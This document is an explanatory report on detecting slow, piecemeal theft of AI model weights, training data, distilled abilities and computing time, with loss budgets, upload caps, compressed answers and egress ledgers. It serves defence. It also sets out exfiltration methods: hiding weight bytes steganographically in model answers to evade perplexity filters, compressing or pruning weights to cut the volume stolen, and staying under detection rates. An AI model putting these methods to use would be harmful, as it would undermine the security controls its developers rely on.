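# Detecting incremental theft of AI model weights, data and compute

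## What incremental theft is and why single-event alarms miss it

Incremental theft means taking something of value in many pieces, each too small to trigger an alarm. At an AI company, the pieces might be slices of a large file copied out over months, or a few bytes hidden in each of a chatbot's answers. The harm comes from the total rather than any one piece, and an ordinary security alarm doesn't track the total. It compares each transfer, request or computing job separately with a fixed limit.

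### Weights, tokens and the way out

A model's weights are the numbers learned in training. A large model has billions of them, and RAND, an American research organisation, says they encode the model's core capabilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on their own hardware, out of reach of the developer's controls. Some developers publish their weights on purpose. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, says in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that the safeguards on those models are "effectively meaningless", because the holder can bypass them. A thief with a stolen copy could bypass its safeguards too.

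Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step of an answer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. A recorded number called the sampling seed determines the draw. In one common method, the seed yields a value between 0 and 1. The software divides that interval among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities and picks the token whose segment contains the value. The same weights, prompt and seed should therefore produce the same answer, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Replay verification, which recomputes an answer to check it, relies on this.

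Inference servers, the machines that produce a model's answers, are hard to defend because they hold the weights, the company's most valuable file, and must also send data to strangers all day. A company can cap or block most kinds of egress (data leaving a protected system) from a data centre, but it can't block the answers without shutting down its service. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate that providers must often let hundreds of gigabytes of traffic in and out each day. They consider a thief who already controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights inside normal-looking answers. Hiding a message in innocent material in this way is called steganography.

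### A limit per event puts no limit on the total

Suppose an alarm fires on any transfer of 10 gigabytes (GB) or more, and the weights fill one terabyte (TB), or 1,000 GB. A thief can send them in 102 transfers of at most 9.9 GB each without triggering the alarm. In general, a limit of *L* per event allows a total of almost *n* × *L* after *n* events, and the rule does not limit *n*.

Lowering the limit on each transfer doesn't help much. With a 1 GB limit, a thief can still take the same terabyte in a little over 1,000 transfers, which is tedious by hand but easy to script, and every legitimate backup above 1 GB sets off the alarm. A limit on daily volume is better because it slows the theft. At 10 GB a day, the terabyte takes 100 days, but the total still grows for as long as the thief continues.

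The pieces don't have to be spread over time either. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights at once. For a 1 TB model, each server would leak 100 MB, a hundredth of the 10 GB limit, and the theft could be over before anyone checks the monitoring data.

Bytes hidden in answers are even harder to catch with a size limit, because they need not make any message longer. To calculate how much traffic a defender must sample, Rinberg and colleagues assume 1 TB of text a day in messages averaging 2 KB, or about 500 million messages. Hiding ten bytes in each message, 0.5% of its average length, would carry out 5 GB a day, or 1 TB in 200 days.

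An alarm can also apply a fixed limit to content instead of size. The simplest version uses pattern rules to flag features such as long runs of digits. A better one flags any message whose perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under a reference model, exceeds a threshold. Both take little compute and would catch someone who pasted raw weights into a chat window. Rinberg and colleagues nonetheless expect a capable thief to evade them by altering only words whose replacements are nearly as likely. Each message would then have an ordinary perplexity, so a filter that scores messages separately would not flag it.

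### Things that run short and things that do not

Weights are the most valuable target, but other assets can also be stolen in pieces. A rival can copy a model's abilities without access to the weights by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. Source code and training data can be taken file by file. Technical know-how is a separate target, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, that the right level of protection depends on the particular insight and on who wants it. Metering outgoing data protects know-how least well, because a terabyte of weights takes time to move over a low-bandwidth connection, whereas a training method may fit in one document too short to exceed any volume limit.

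Unlike copying weights or data, stealing computing time takes something away from the owner. After a copy, the company still has every weight and file it had before, so an inventory finds nothing missing. When a thief uses an hour of processor time, the owner has paid for that hour and cannot use it. Symantec, a security company, says in Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (2026) that stolen access to a model always uses up someone's processing time, if the model is self-hosted, or someone's money, if it is a commercial model that charges per token.

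This difference determines how a defender can look for theft. For computing time, the defender can subtract approved jobs, idle time and faults from the hours available, then investigate any hours left over. Copying information leaves no such gap, so the defender has to monitor the routes by which it could leave, or test whether what passes through them is what it appears to be. Some thefts involve both kinds of loss. For example, someone who queries a commercial model with a stolen key runs up a bill that the owner can see, but also takes the model's answers, which the owner cannot detect from the bill.

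A thief can use a stolen hour of computing immediately, but a tenth of a model's weights is probably of little use to someone who wants to run the model. A defender who notices the theft at that point has lost data but may still have prevented the harm.

### Three speeds of theft

How much time the defender has depends on the leak rate. Rinberg and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

| Speed | Time to a complete copy | The defender's position |
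|---|---|---|
| Fast | Too short for people to step in | Only automatic limits can act |
| Intermediate | Days or weeks | An incident team can detect the leak and may be able to stop it |
| Slow | Months or years | The model may have lost its value before the copy is complete |

The 10,000-server example belongs in the top row. Detection is useful in the other two rows because a working detector forces the thief to choose between moving quickly, at the risk of being caught, and staying below the rate it can detect. A detector that never catches anyone can therefore still be useful, provided the undetectable rate is low enough.

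Rinberg and colleagues estimate how much replay verification would slow a thief. If a 1 TB model sits behind a terabyte of traffic a day, an unwatched thief could steal it in about a day, but a thief limited to what their scheme would let through would need more than 200 days. The estimate assumes that the logs and the checking machine are trustworthy and that the thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as a stolen backup or a signal hidden in the timing of answers.

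It is less clear whether 200 days is long enough. The claim that slow theft hardly matters assumes the model will become outdated, which is a bigger problem for a thief who wants to sell a competing product than for one who wants a model without safeguards. A model that could help with a dangerous task when it was new can still do so a year later, even if better ones have come out.

### False alarms, missed thefts and delay

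An alarm can fire when no theft has happened (a false alarm) or fail to fire during a theft (a missed theft). It can also fire correctly but late, and whatever is taken during that detection delay is already gone. A small invented example shows how one setting affects all three.

A server sends out 100 GB on an average day, with a standard deviation, the usual measure of day-to-day spread, of 10 GB. A thief adds 5 GB a day, enough to complete 1 TB in 200 days. The security team sets an alarm on each day's volume. If the days vary independently and follow a bell curve, the averages come out like this:

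| Alarm limit for one day | Innocent traffic: one false alarm every | During the theft: first alarm after | Lost by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 GB | 741 days | 161 days | about 800 GB |
| 120 GB | 44 days | 15 days | 75 GB |
| 110 GB | 6 days | 3 days | 16 GB |

With a 130 GB limit, false alarms are rare, but there is a 29% chance that the whole theft triggers no alarm. A 120 GB limit is more likely to catch the theft, but it also triggers a false alarm about every six weeks. The analyst can't tell the two kinds of alarm apart by examining that one day more closely, because a day of 121 or 125 GB during the theft looks the same as an innocent busy day. After the third or fourth such alarm, somebody raises the limit.

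The basic reason to add up evidence before deciding is that a small daily theft becomes easier to distinguish from ordinary variation as it accumulates. Over 100 days the thief adds 500 GB, while the standard deviation of a 100-day total is only about 100 GB, because high and low days partly cancel. The excess is half a standard deviation on any single day but five standard deviations over the whole period. Detection is harder in practice because real traffic grows and has weekly patterns, and the defender has to estimate the baseline.

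Single-event alarms work even less well at large scale, because false alarms grow with traffic. At 500 million messages a day, a filter that wrongly flags one message in a million produces 500 false alarms a day. A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token, per message, per day or per year.

A defender who adds up evidence over time has to decide what to group together. A thief might put all the stolen data into one user's answers, into the first token of many users' answers, or into the output of one processor. A running total per user would expose the first pattern but could easily miss the other two. Rinberg and colleagues argue that no way of pooling evidence is right for every case, because the defender doesn't know in advance how the thief will spread the theft. They leave the security team to choose the unit (user, request or machine) and the length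 of time over which evidence accumulates, so a large part of the practical problem remains unsolved.

### What has actually happened

Searches of news coverage up to December 2026 found no confirmed case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights piece by piece. To study the hidden-bytes theft described above, Rinberg and colleagues ran four models with published weights and 3 to 30 billion parameters. They calculated an upper bound on how much data a thief could hide in the models' answers, but did not stage a theft.

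There is evidence that model weights are exposed to theft. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, stood at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale of security for model weights. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, but stopping the standard operations of the most capable states requires level 4. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official quoted in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, thought the companies were "not even fully" at level 3. None of this is a report that anyone took the weights.

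Copying leaves the original in place, single-event alarms miss slow copying, and a company that discovered it might not announce it. The lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence against incremental theft than it would be against a theft that removed something, though it is not evidence that incremental theft is happening. How much reassurance to take from it is a matter of judgement.

The record is fuller for other assets. OffSeq's *US says Chinese firms extracted billions of tokens from frontier AI models* (2026) reports that in September 2026 American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation since at least late 2024. Theft of computing time is also well documented. In the summer of 2026, Symantec set up a decoy that posed as an unprotected model, and it drew more than 127,000 outside requests, according to Help Net Security. Most were scans and attempts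 with stolen keys, but one group sent the decoy its full working instructions, which directed the hijacked model to attack other systems for up to 100,000 steps at its owner's expense. The decoy recorded attempts against itself, so it doesn't measure how much computing time thieves have taken elsewhere.

One case at Anthropic shows how long unauthorised use can run. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain a key to the company's models, then used the models for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks they could use Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. Nobody took weights. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it from an outside tip, but by then the access had been open for several weeks.

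## Deciding how much cumulative loss is dangerous

A defender who adds up small losses needs a total at which to act. This total, called the loss budget, is the most a company is prepared to lose over a stated period, in any number of transfers. It covers only data the defender can't account for, because a service that sends out a terabyte of answers a day would otherwise exceed any sensible budget within a day.

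For model weights, the budget depends on the size of the file, how much a thief could shrink it, what a partial copy is worth and how long the weights stay valuable. The company can look up the size but has to estimate the rest.

### The size of the file

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that the large size of model weights might make them much easier to protect than secrets such as emails and source code. That size is the number of weights multiplied by the bits each one takes up, and outsiders can only estimate it for most commercial models. A commenter on the LessWrong post *text compression can help secure model weights* estimated 1.5 to 3 TB for Grok-3 and Grok-4, using Elon Musk's figure of 3 trillion weights and assuming 4 or 8 bits per weight. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report refers to "multi-terabyte model weights".

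The total amount of data leaving a data centre matters because it limits how much even a clever attacker can steal. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) note in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB.

The bound protects much less when only a small part of the model is secret. Some companies run a public model with a private adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises the model. The LessWrong post puts a typical adapter at 10 to 200 MB. At the rate of a small team's ordinary outgoing traffic, about 0.7 GB a day, an adapter could be copied out in between 20 minutes and 8 hours.

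### How far a thief could shrink it

A thief who wants an exact copy can't compress the weights much. Cloudflare's *Unweight*, a compression system that preserves a model's outputs bit for bit, shrinks them by only 15–22%. Developers who accept small errors often serve models at a half or a quarter of their original size, but those models still have to run efficiently in compressed form. A thief could compress the weights further, because they can accept a file that needs retraining before it is usable.

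In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) measured how much compression could help a thief. They compressed two small open Qwen2 models, retrained them briefly, and tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction from 16 bits | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | none | 56.5% |
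| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | none | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

Brown and colleagues' headline figure of 16-fold compression (strictly, 14-fold) comes from the 1.15-bit version of the smaller model, which lost 1.6 points on the exam. It lost more at predicting ordinary web text, where the probability it gave to the correct next token typically fell by about a third. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, so the retraining didn't just teach the model the answers.

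The larger model fared worse. It lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, and at 3 bits an existing compression method designed for everyday use did just as well. But it was retrained on only 50 million tokens, compared with 1 billion for the smaller model, so the experiment can't separate the effect of model size from that of less retraining.

Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, and suggest that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 might shrink 160-fold. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They didn't run full evaluations on the compressed Llama, and closely matching weights don't guarantee good answers. The estimate is a reason to leave a safety margin, but it is too speculative to plan around.

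A compression ratio also depends on how many bits each weight had before compression. If a company already stores its weights at 4 bits each, shrinking them to 1.15 bits is only a 3.5-fold reduction. It is safer to multiply the number of weights by the fewest bits per weight at which the model still works. At 1.15 bits each, 3 trillion weights come to about 430 GB, whatever format the company uses.

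A developer can try to make the weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a model for this purpose and made its weights 3–10% harder to compress, which hardly changes the budget.

### What part of a copy is worth

Brown and colleagues assume that a partial copy is far less valuable than a complete one. This is reasonable for an arbitrary slice of the file, because each layer of a model works on the output of the layer before it. The assumption is less safe for mixture-of-experts models, which keep most of their weights in alternative subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token.

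*Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) reports that removing half the experts from two recent open models caused no statistically detectable loss on the main coding benchmark. Almost all the damage was to abilities other than coding. A thief who wanted only a coding model might therefore need to steal little more than half the file.

The thief would have to pick the right half, though. Jha compared five ways of choosing which experts to keep in two models, and the best method for each model did badly on the other. In one of these cases, the model collapsed when Jha removed more experts. But an intruder who controls an inference server has the whole model available to test different choices, so a budget that treats half a copy as harmless is too generous.

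A defender can also try to stop a thief from combining stolen pieces. One proposal is to rearrange the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's answers, so that pieces taken at different times don't fit together. Brown and colleagues found that a thief could largely undo the rearrangement mathematically. In their test on a single layer, recovering useful weights took only tens of training steps, although recovering every layer at once was much harder. Until someone finds a rearrangement that is harder to reverse, pieces taken months apart should count towards the same total.

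### How long the weights stay valuable

Karvonen (2024), in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*, calculated that a thief limited to 1 GB a day would need 2,000 days to take GPT-4, assuming the model is 2 TB. Few competitors would want a model that was five and a half years old. Karvonen noted that compression could shorten the theft. A 16-fold reduction in size would cut it to 125 days, and the model might still be on sale by then.

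Greenblatt's proposal relies on older models mattering less. He would place a weaker model outside the most secure part of the data centre, and suggests that GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 might serve when GPT-5 is the model to protect. This works if the company mainly fears losing its lead. If it fears misuse, the period should run until the model's dangerous abilities are easy to get elsewhere.

A new release may not make the stolen pieces useless either. Reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, changes few weights at each step. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes runs in which more than 98% of weights, rounded to the 16-bit format the models run in, were identical after up to eight steps. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports sending such updates exactly, using 60 to 101 times less data than the full model. Both results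 concern training steps, whereas a public release may come after thousands of steps or start from a new model. But if a release is only a light revision, a thief who already has the old version may need to steal only the differences.

### A worked budget

For example, a mixture-of-experts model with 1 trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up 1 TB. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, it takes up 144 GB. If thieves would settle for half the experts, and nearly all the weights are in the experts, they need only about 72 GB. This pessimistically assumes that the two savings combine fully. Halving the result again, as a margin for better compression, gives a budget of 36 GB.

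Spread over a two-year working life, a budget of 36 GB allows a loss of about 49 MB a day. The ten-bytes-per-message theft described earlier, at 5 GB a day, would use it up in about a week. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a theft under replay verification would take more than 200 days, but they treat the weights as incompressible. At the same leak rate, the compressed 144 GB version would take 29 days to steal.

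The total shouldn't reset each month, because the thief keeps the data already stolen. A 36 GB budget that resets monthly would allow 864 GB over the two years. The alarm also has to go off well before the total reaches the budget, since the leak continues while the security team investigates.

### The odds that a theft finishes

A budget sets how much loss is too much, but the defender also needs to know how likely a thief is to get that far. Brown and colleagues use a simple model. They first calculate how many days the theft takes:

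*T* = (*M* × *c*) / (*E* × *N* × *s*)

Here *M* is the size of the model in bits and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, *N* is the number of user accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data.

They then assume that the defender has the same probability *p* of discovering the theft each day. The thief goes undetected for one day with probability 1 − *p*, and for all *T* days with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*.

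Their example is a model of 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB, and a thief who has a 0.1% chance of being detected each day. On their upper estimates for a text-only service, the thief can move 600 MB a day. Stealing the full file would take 6,000 days, and the thief would have about one chance in 400 of finishing. If the file were compressed 32-fold, the theft would take 188 days and have an 83% chance of success, but that is more compression than anything in the table above. With the better-supported 14-fold compression, the theft would take about 430 days and have a 65% chance of success.

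If each user also receives one image a day, the thief can move about 31 GB a day. Even without compression, moving the full file then takes 118 days, and the theft succeeds 89% of the time. The choice of service can matter as much as how compressible the weights are.

A higher detection rate makes the effect of compression easier to see. If *p* is 1% and the uncompressed theft takes 200 days, the thief succeeds with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%. If compression cuts the theft to 12 days, the probability rises to 0.99^12, or about 89%. To hold the thief to a 5% chance at this detection rate, the defender would have to make the theft last 298 days. For the 144 GB file, the defender would have to limit the leak to about 480 MB a day.

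### When the daily chance of detection changes

A constant *p* implies, oddly, that the thief should always go as fast as possible, because every extra day adds risk and extra volume adds none. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores how a thief's increased activity might raise the chance of detection. It also leaves out the computing needed to compress the weights on the compromised servers, which could expose the thief.

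The next table shows how much the assumption matters. Each cell gives the thief's probability of success, and each row starts from the same theft, a full copy taken over 200 days with a 1% daily chance of detection.

| Daily chance of detection | Full copy over 200 days | Compressed copy over 12 days | Compressed copy over 200 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 13% | 89% | 13% |
| Proportional to daily volume | 13% | 89% | 89% |
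| Proportional to the square of daily volume | 13% | 89% | 99% |

If detection is proportional to volume, only the total leaked matters, however fast it leaves, and a budget in gigabytes fits this case best. The bottom row roughly describes how evidence builds up when a defender tests noisy traffic for a small excess. Halving the daily leak cuts each day's evidence to a quarter. Slower leaking is then harder to detect, so a thief who compresses the weights does best by leaking less each day over the same 200 days.

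A constant *p* also assumes that the defender accumulates no evidence, so a theft is no easier to detect on its 199th day than on its first. In a system that keeps evidence, the daily chance of detection should rise as the theft goes on. Suppose it starts at 0.01% and climbs by 0.01 percentage points a day, reaching 2% on day 200. The 200-day theft still succeeds about 13% of the time, but the 12-day theft now succeeds 99% of the time instead of 89%. Compression therefore helps the thief even more than it would with a constant *p*, because a shorter theft leaves less time for evidence to build up.

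Data on real intrusions don't fit a single value of *p* either. In the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). The median for espionage cases was 122 days, and cases involving BRICKSTORM, a stealthy backdoor, averaged 393 days. A constant *p* would have to be 4.8% a day to produce the 14-day median, and only about one intrusion in 400 would then last 122 days.

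Using the espionage median instead gives a *p* of about 0.6%, so a 200-day theft would succeed about a third of the time. The true *p* may be even lower, because Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody eventually found. But few of the victims were AI companies metering the traffic around their weights, which might make detection more likely.

The right detection rate, *p*, therefore depends on which thief the company is worried about. Anthropic designed the protections in its February report against most non-state attackers, and placed nation-states and sophisticated insiders outside their scope. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) addresses top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions.

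Evidence from earlier days also helps only if somebody keeps it. Mandiant warns that the usual 90 days of logs is too short to reconstruct the longest intrusions. A company can store daily totals for years because they take almost no space, but an investigator also needs the logs to see what made up each total.

### Assets that need another unit

Gigabytes are a poor measure of distillation, because a model's answers are small and are meant to be sent out. The 36 GB budget for weights would allow 18 million answers of 2 KB each. A billion tokens of English text is only about 4 GB, and American agencies have alleged distillation involving billions of tokens.

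The rival's gain depends on how useful the answers are for training. A model may learn much more from a thousand worked solutions to different hard problems than from a thousand copies of the same easy answer. The defender should therefore count useful training examples, leaving out duplicates and trivial exchanges. If a group of accounts makes a million requests and 80% are near-duplicates, the count should be 200,000. Deciding which examples are useful takes judgement, so this total will always be less exact than a count of bytes. The loss is also less complete than a loss of weights, because models distilled through queries typically perform much worse than the original, as Brown and colleagues note.

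A company concerned about the cost of stolen computing time can measure it in GPU-hours (a GPU is the kind of processor that trains and runs most AI models). If the company is concerned that someone will train a dangerous model on the stolen time, it should count arithmetic operations instead, because a new chip performs far more of them per hour than an old one. The operations add up even when the thefts are months apart, because a thief can save a half-trained model and resume training later.

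A compute limit that is safe this year may also be too high next year, because training methods improve. Anthropic (2026) warns in its *Advanced AI Framework* that the number of operations needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time. The limit for weights can instead be raised as they age, because old weights tend to lose value.

### Secrets too small to meter

A budget in bytes makes no sense for some secrets. A typical encryption key is 32 bytes long, and a thief who already has an encrypted backup of the weights needs only that key to read the whole terabyte. 10 GB of traffic can carry at most 10 GB of secrets, but that is enough for more than 300 million such keys.

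Access credentials pose the same problem. Mandiant investigated a case in which malware called QUIETVAULT used an AI tool on the victim's machine to help find and steal access tokens for GitHub and NPM, two services that host software. In the case of Anthropic's contractors, a single key was enough. According to The Next Web, Mythos Preview was running without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests.

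Even one stolen copy of a small secret is too many, so the defender has to control how people use the secret instead of measuring how much data leaves. This can work well for credentials. Anthropic requires privileged users to log in again every hour, and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations even when the credentials are valid. A stolen token should then be useless on the thief's own machines.

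A thief who has both an encrypted backup and its decryption key can unlock the backup offline, where the company cannot block access. Changing the key afterwards protects future backups but not the stolen one. So the company should count an encrypted backup that leaves its control as a loss of the full weights, unless it is certain that the key never left its control.

### Budgets side by side

The figures below are illustrative. The weights row comes from the worked example, and a company would have to replace the other rows with its own estimates.

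| Asset | Unit | Illustrative budget | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a 1 TB model | Unexplained outgoing data | 36 GB | Working life of the model, here two years |
| Private 100 MB adapter for a public model | Unexplained outgoing data | 5 MB | As long as the adapter is in use |
| Model abilities, through distillation | Useful training examples per linked group of accounts | 50,000 | Working life of the model |
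| Training data | Distinct records | 1% of the collection | As long as the data is valuable |
| Computing time, as a cost | Unaccounted-for GPU-hours | 1,000 | One month |
| Computing time, as a route to a dangerous model | Unaccounted-for operations | 1% of a training run of concern | One year, then recalculated |
| Encrypted backup of the weights | Copies outside the company's control | 0 | As long as the weights are valuable |
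| Decryption keys and access credentials | Copies outside approved systems | 0 | As long as the secret opens anything |

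## Limiting and metering what leaves

A company can keep theft within a loss budget in two ways, which work best together. An upload cap stops data from leaving faster than a set rate, even if nobody notices the theft. A ledger records what left and compares it with what should have left, so the company can detect theft.

### How a cap works

A cap applies to everything that crosses a boundary, however the thief divides it up, unlike an alarm that checks single events. The simplest cap is a slow cable. A 100-gigabit link, common in modern data centres, could carry out a 1 TB model in 80 seconds. A 10-megabit link can carry at most 108 GB a day, so stealing the same model would take more than nine days, even if the thief controlled every server behind the link.

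Traffic comes in bursts, so software caps usually let the sender save up some capacity. The allowance grows at a steady rate *r* until it reaches a maximum *b*, and every byte sent uses some of it. The most that can leave in a time *t* is therefore *b* + *r* × *t*. If *r* is 100 GB a day and *b* is 10 GB, a thief could send at most 10 GB at once, 110 GB in a day, or 3,010 GB in 30 days, so the saved capacity adds little to the total over a long theft.

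The cap should apply to data leaving the machines that hold the weights. If it applies only at the edge of the company's network, a thief can move the weights to an employee's laptop at full speed and take them out some other way.

### Greenblatt's argument

A cap can't be lower than the traffic customers need, so it only helps if a model's answers are small compared with its weights. Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 proposal for Redwood Research gives a reason to expect this for a company's best model. Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, developers train a model on about 20 tokens per weight. Greenblatt expects the model to process at most ten to a hundred times that many tokens in use, and possibly fewer than in training. He reasons that a company with much heavier use would do better to spend more on training. Most of the tokens processed in use are prompts, which the data centre doesn't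 have to send out.

Suppose a model generates 20 tokens per weight over its whole life, and each weight takes up one byte. As plain text, at about four bytes per token, the output would be 80 times the size of the model. Greenblatt hopes compression could reduce it to 0.1 bits per token, or a quarter of the model's size. If the outgoing connection were limited to that much data, a thief who took it over for the model's whole life still couldn't get a full, uncompressed copy. With ten times as many tokens, the compressed output would be two and a half times the size of the model, so a limit high enough to allow it would also allow a full copy to leave.

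Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would at least be a useful line of defence. He said he wasn't a security expert and had spent 30 to 50 hours on the idea, so these estimates are informed guesses.

More recent traffic estimates are less favourable. In the discussion of *text compression can help secure model weights*, a commenter estimated that a large data centre sends out 1 to 10 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is 1 to 10 TB. The estimate assumes, among other things, that a tenth of all tokens are output and that Google divides its load among ten data centres. If it is roughly right, capping outgoing data without compressing the text would delay a full copy by only about a day. Long hidden reasoning doesn't necessarily make this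 worse, because it can stay inside the data centre.

### What companies and standards have adopted

Anthropic introduced upload limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as "preliminary" and more experimental than Anthropic's other new controls. Anthropic didn't publish the rate. It said it aimed to lower the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights without being detected first, even with much of the system compromised. It also reported that setting the limits had an immediate benefit, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why.

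The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, which is meant to defend against the most capable state attackers, goes further. It places every system with direct access to the weights in a "Weight Enclave" and requires hardware to limit the rate at which data leaves the enclave. Each company chooses its own limit, low enough to make theft infeasible within an acceptable time. The draft suggests that companies stay under the limit by removing the model's reasoning from answers before they leave, or by sending out summaries of results instead of raw data.

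The draft also says the cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and calls for other controls where it isn't. A busy public chatbot might produce too much output for the cap to work. But the draft mainly covers a company that uses its best models internally to automate research, on a network with no outside connections. Much of that work can stay inside the enclave.

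Thiergart and colleagues don't allow direct network links between enclaves, so any transfer above the limit has to travel on encrypted drives. They acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

A device can enforce a cap on outgoing data without interpreting the data. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* distinguishes limits on the amount and rate of communication from network taps, which usually collect the content. A device that only counts bytes can be very simple, which makes it easier to check for flaws, but it cannot distinguish a gigabyte of stolen weights from a gigabyte of ordinary text.

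### Compressing answers to lower the cap

If legitimate answers take up less space, the company can lower the cap without turning customers away. This helps the defender because text compresses much better than weights do. A thief can shrink the weights too, as Brown and colleagues showed, but this makes the model somewhat worse.

The main technique, arithmetic coding, uses a language model to predict the text. The higher the probability the model assigns to the next token, the fewer bits that token takes. A token with probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a 90% probability takes about 0.15 bits and one with a one-in-a-thousand probability takes about 10. The receiver runs the same model to get the same predictions, then uses them with the bits to recover the exact text.

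Greenblatt would put the strong model in an inner data centre and a weaker one, whose theft the company could tolerate, in both that data centre and an outer one. The inner site generates the answer, compresses it using the weak model's predictions, and sends only the compressed version over the capped link. The outer site, which already has the prompt, decompresses the answer and sends it to the customer.

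In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues measured how much a language model can compress text. A general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model reduced the text of real chatbot conversations to 0.18 of its original size. They then trained ten adapters, each for one topic, and chose one for each conversation from the prompt alone. This lowered the ratio to 0.10, although the choice was right only 55% of the time. Always using the right adapter gave 0.09. The ratio fell most for computer code, from 0.28 to 0.10.

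These ratios compare the compressed text with token ID numbers, which take roughly 15 bits each. A token of plain English takes about 32 bits, so the ratios understate the saving for plain text. Even so, a ratio of 0.09 is about 1.4 bits per token, well above the 0.1 bits per token that Greenblatt hoped for.

A company can compress its model's output further if it accepts a different wording. When Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues asked the model to rewrite its solutions to competition maths problems as briefly as possible, the compression ratio fell to between 0.034 and 0.039. In their most extreme method, a small model drafts an answer and then asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions. The large model can work out what the small one will ask, so only its ten one-bit answers have to leave.

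The table applies these ratios to 1 TB of text a day and a 1 TB model. It assumes the cap exactly matches the compressed traffic. The last column uses the 36 GB budget worked out earlier.

| Method | Ratio | Cap per day | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take 36 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 1 | 1,000 GB | 1 day | 52 minutes |
| General-purpose model | 0.18 | 180 GB | 5.6 days | 5 hours |
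| Adapter chosen from the prompt | 0.10 | 100 GB | 10 days | 9 hours |
| Brief rewriting (maths) | 0.034 | 34 GB | 29 days | 25 hours |
| Ten yes-or-no questions | 0.0006–0.0037 | 0.6–3.7 GB | 9 months to 4.6 years | 10 to 60 days |

The bottom row is much less reliable than the others. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues tested the question method on problems that the small model had failed and the large one had solved. When the large model answered its questions, the small model solved 7% to 72% of these problems, depending on the benchmark. But it did almost as well when it answered its own questions. The large model's answers added at most 9 percentage points on any of the eight benchmarks, and on two the results were slightly worse. The large model also had the correct solutions, which it wouldn't have in normal use.

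Answers that the question method can't handle have to be sent another way, and they soon make up most of the traffic. If the method worked for 30% of the text and the rest was compressed to 0.10 of its size, the company would still have to send 71 GB a day. For now, a planner should probably count on the 0.10 row.

Even the setup in that row takes some engineering. The two copies of the weak model have to produce identical predictions, and small rounding differences between machines can garble the rest of a message. The cap also needs room for busy periods. If compressed answers average 100 GB a day and the cap is 150 GB, a thief can use the spare 50 GB without delaying any customers, and would get 36 GB out in about 17 hours.

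A cap at these levels gives the company hours or days to respond. To use that time, it has to know what the traffic consists of.

### Building the ledger

The ledger starts with a list of every route by which data can leave. Anthropic considered theft over the network, through employees' devices and through outside services, as well as physical break-ins and attacks on suppliers. RAND's catalogue of controls includes separating the systems that process weights and limiting physical entry. If a model also runs in a partner's data centre, the routes out of that centre belong on the list too.

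Each exit then needs its own quota, because if they shared one, a thief could use whatever capacity was left over by exits with little traffic. The figures below are invented for the 1 TB model and assume that answers are uncompressed.

| Exit | Quota per day | What each entry must match |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to customers | 1,200 GB | An open request |
| Researchers' downloads | 20 MB | A named person and an approved purpose |
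| Monitoring summaries | 20 MB | A fixed format and schedule |
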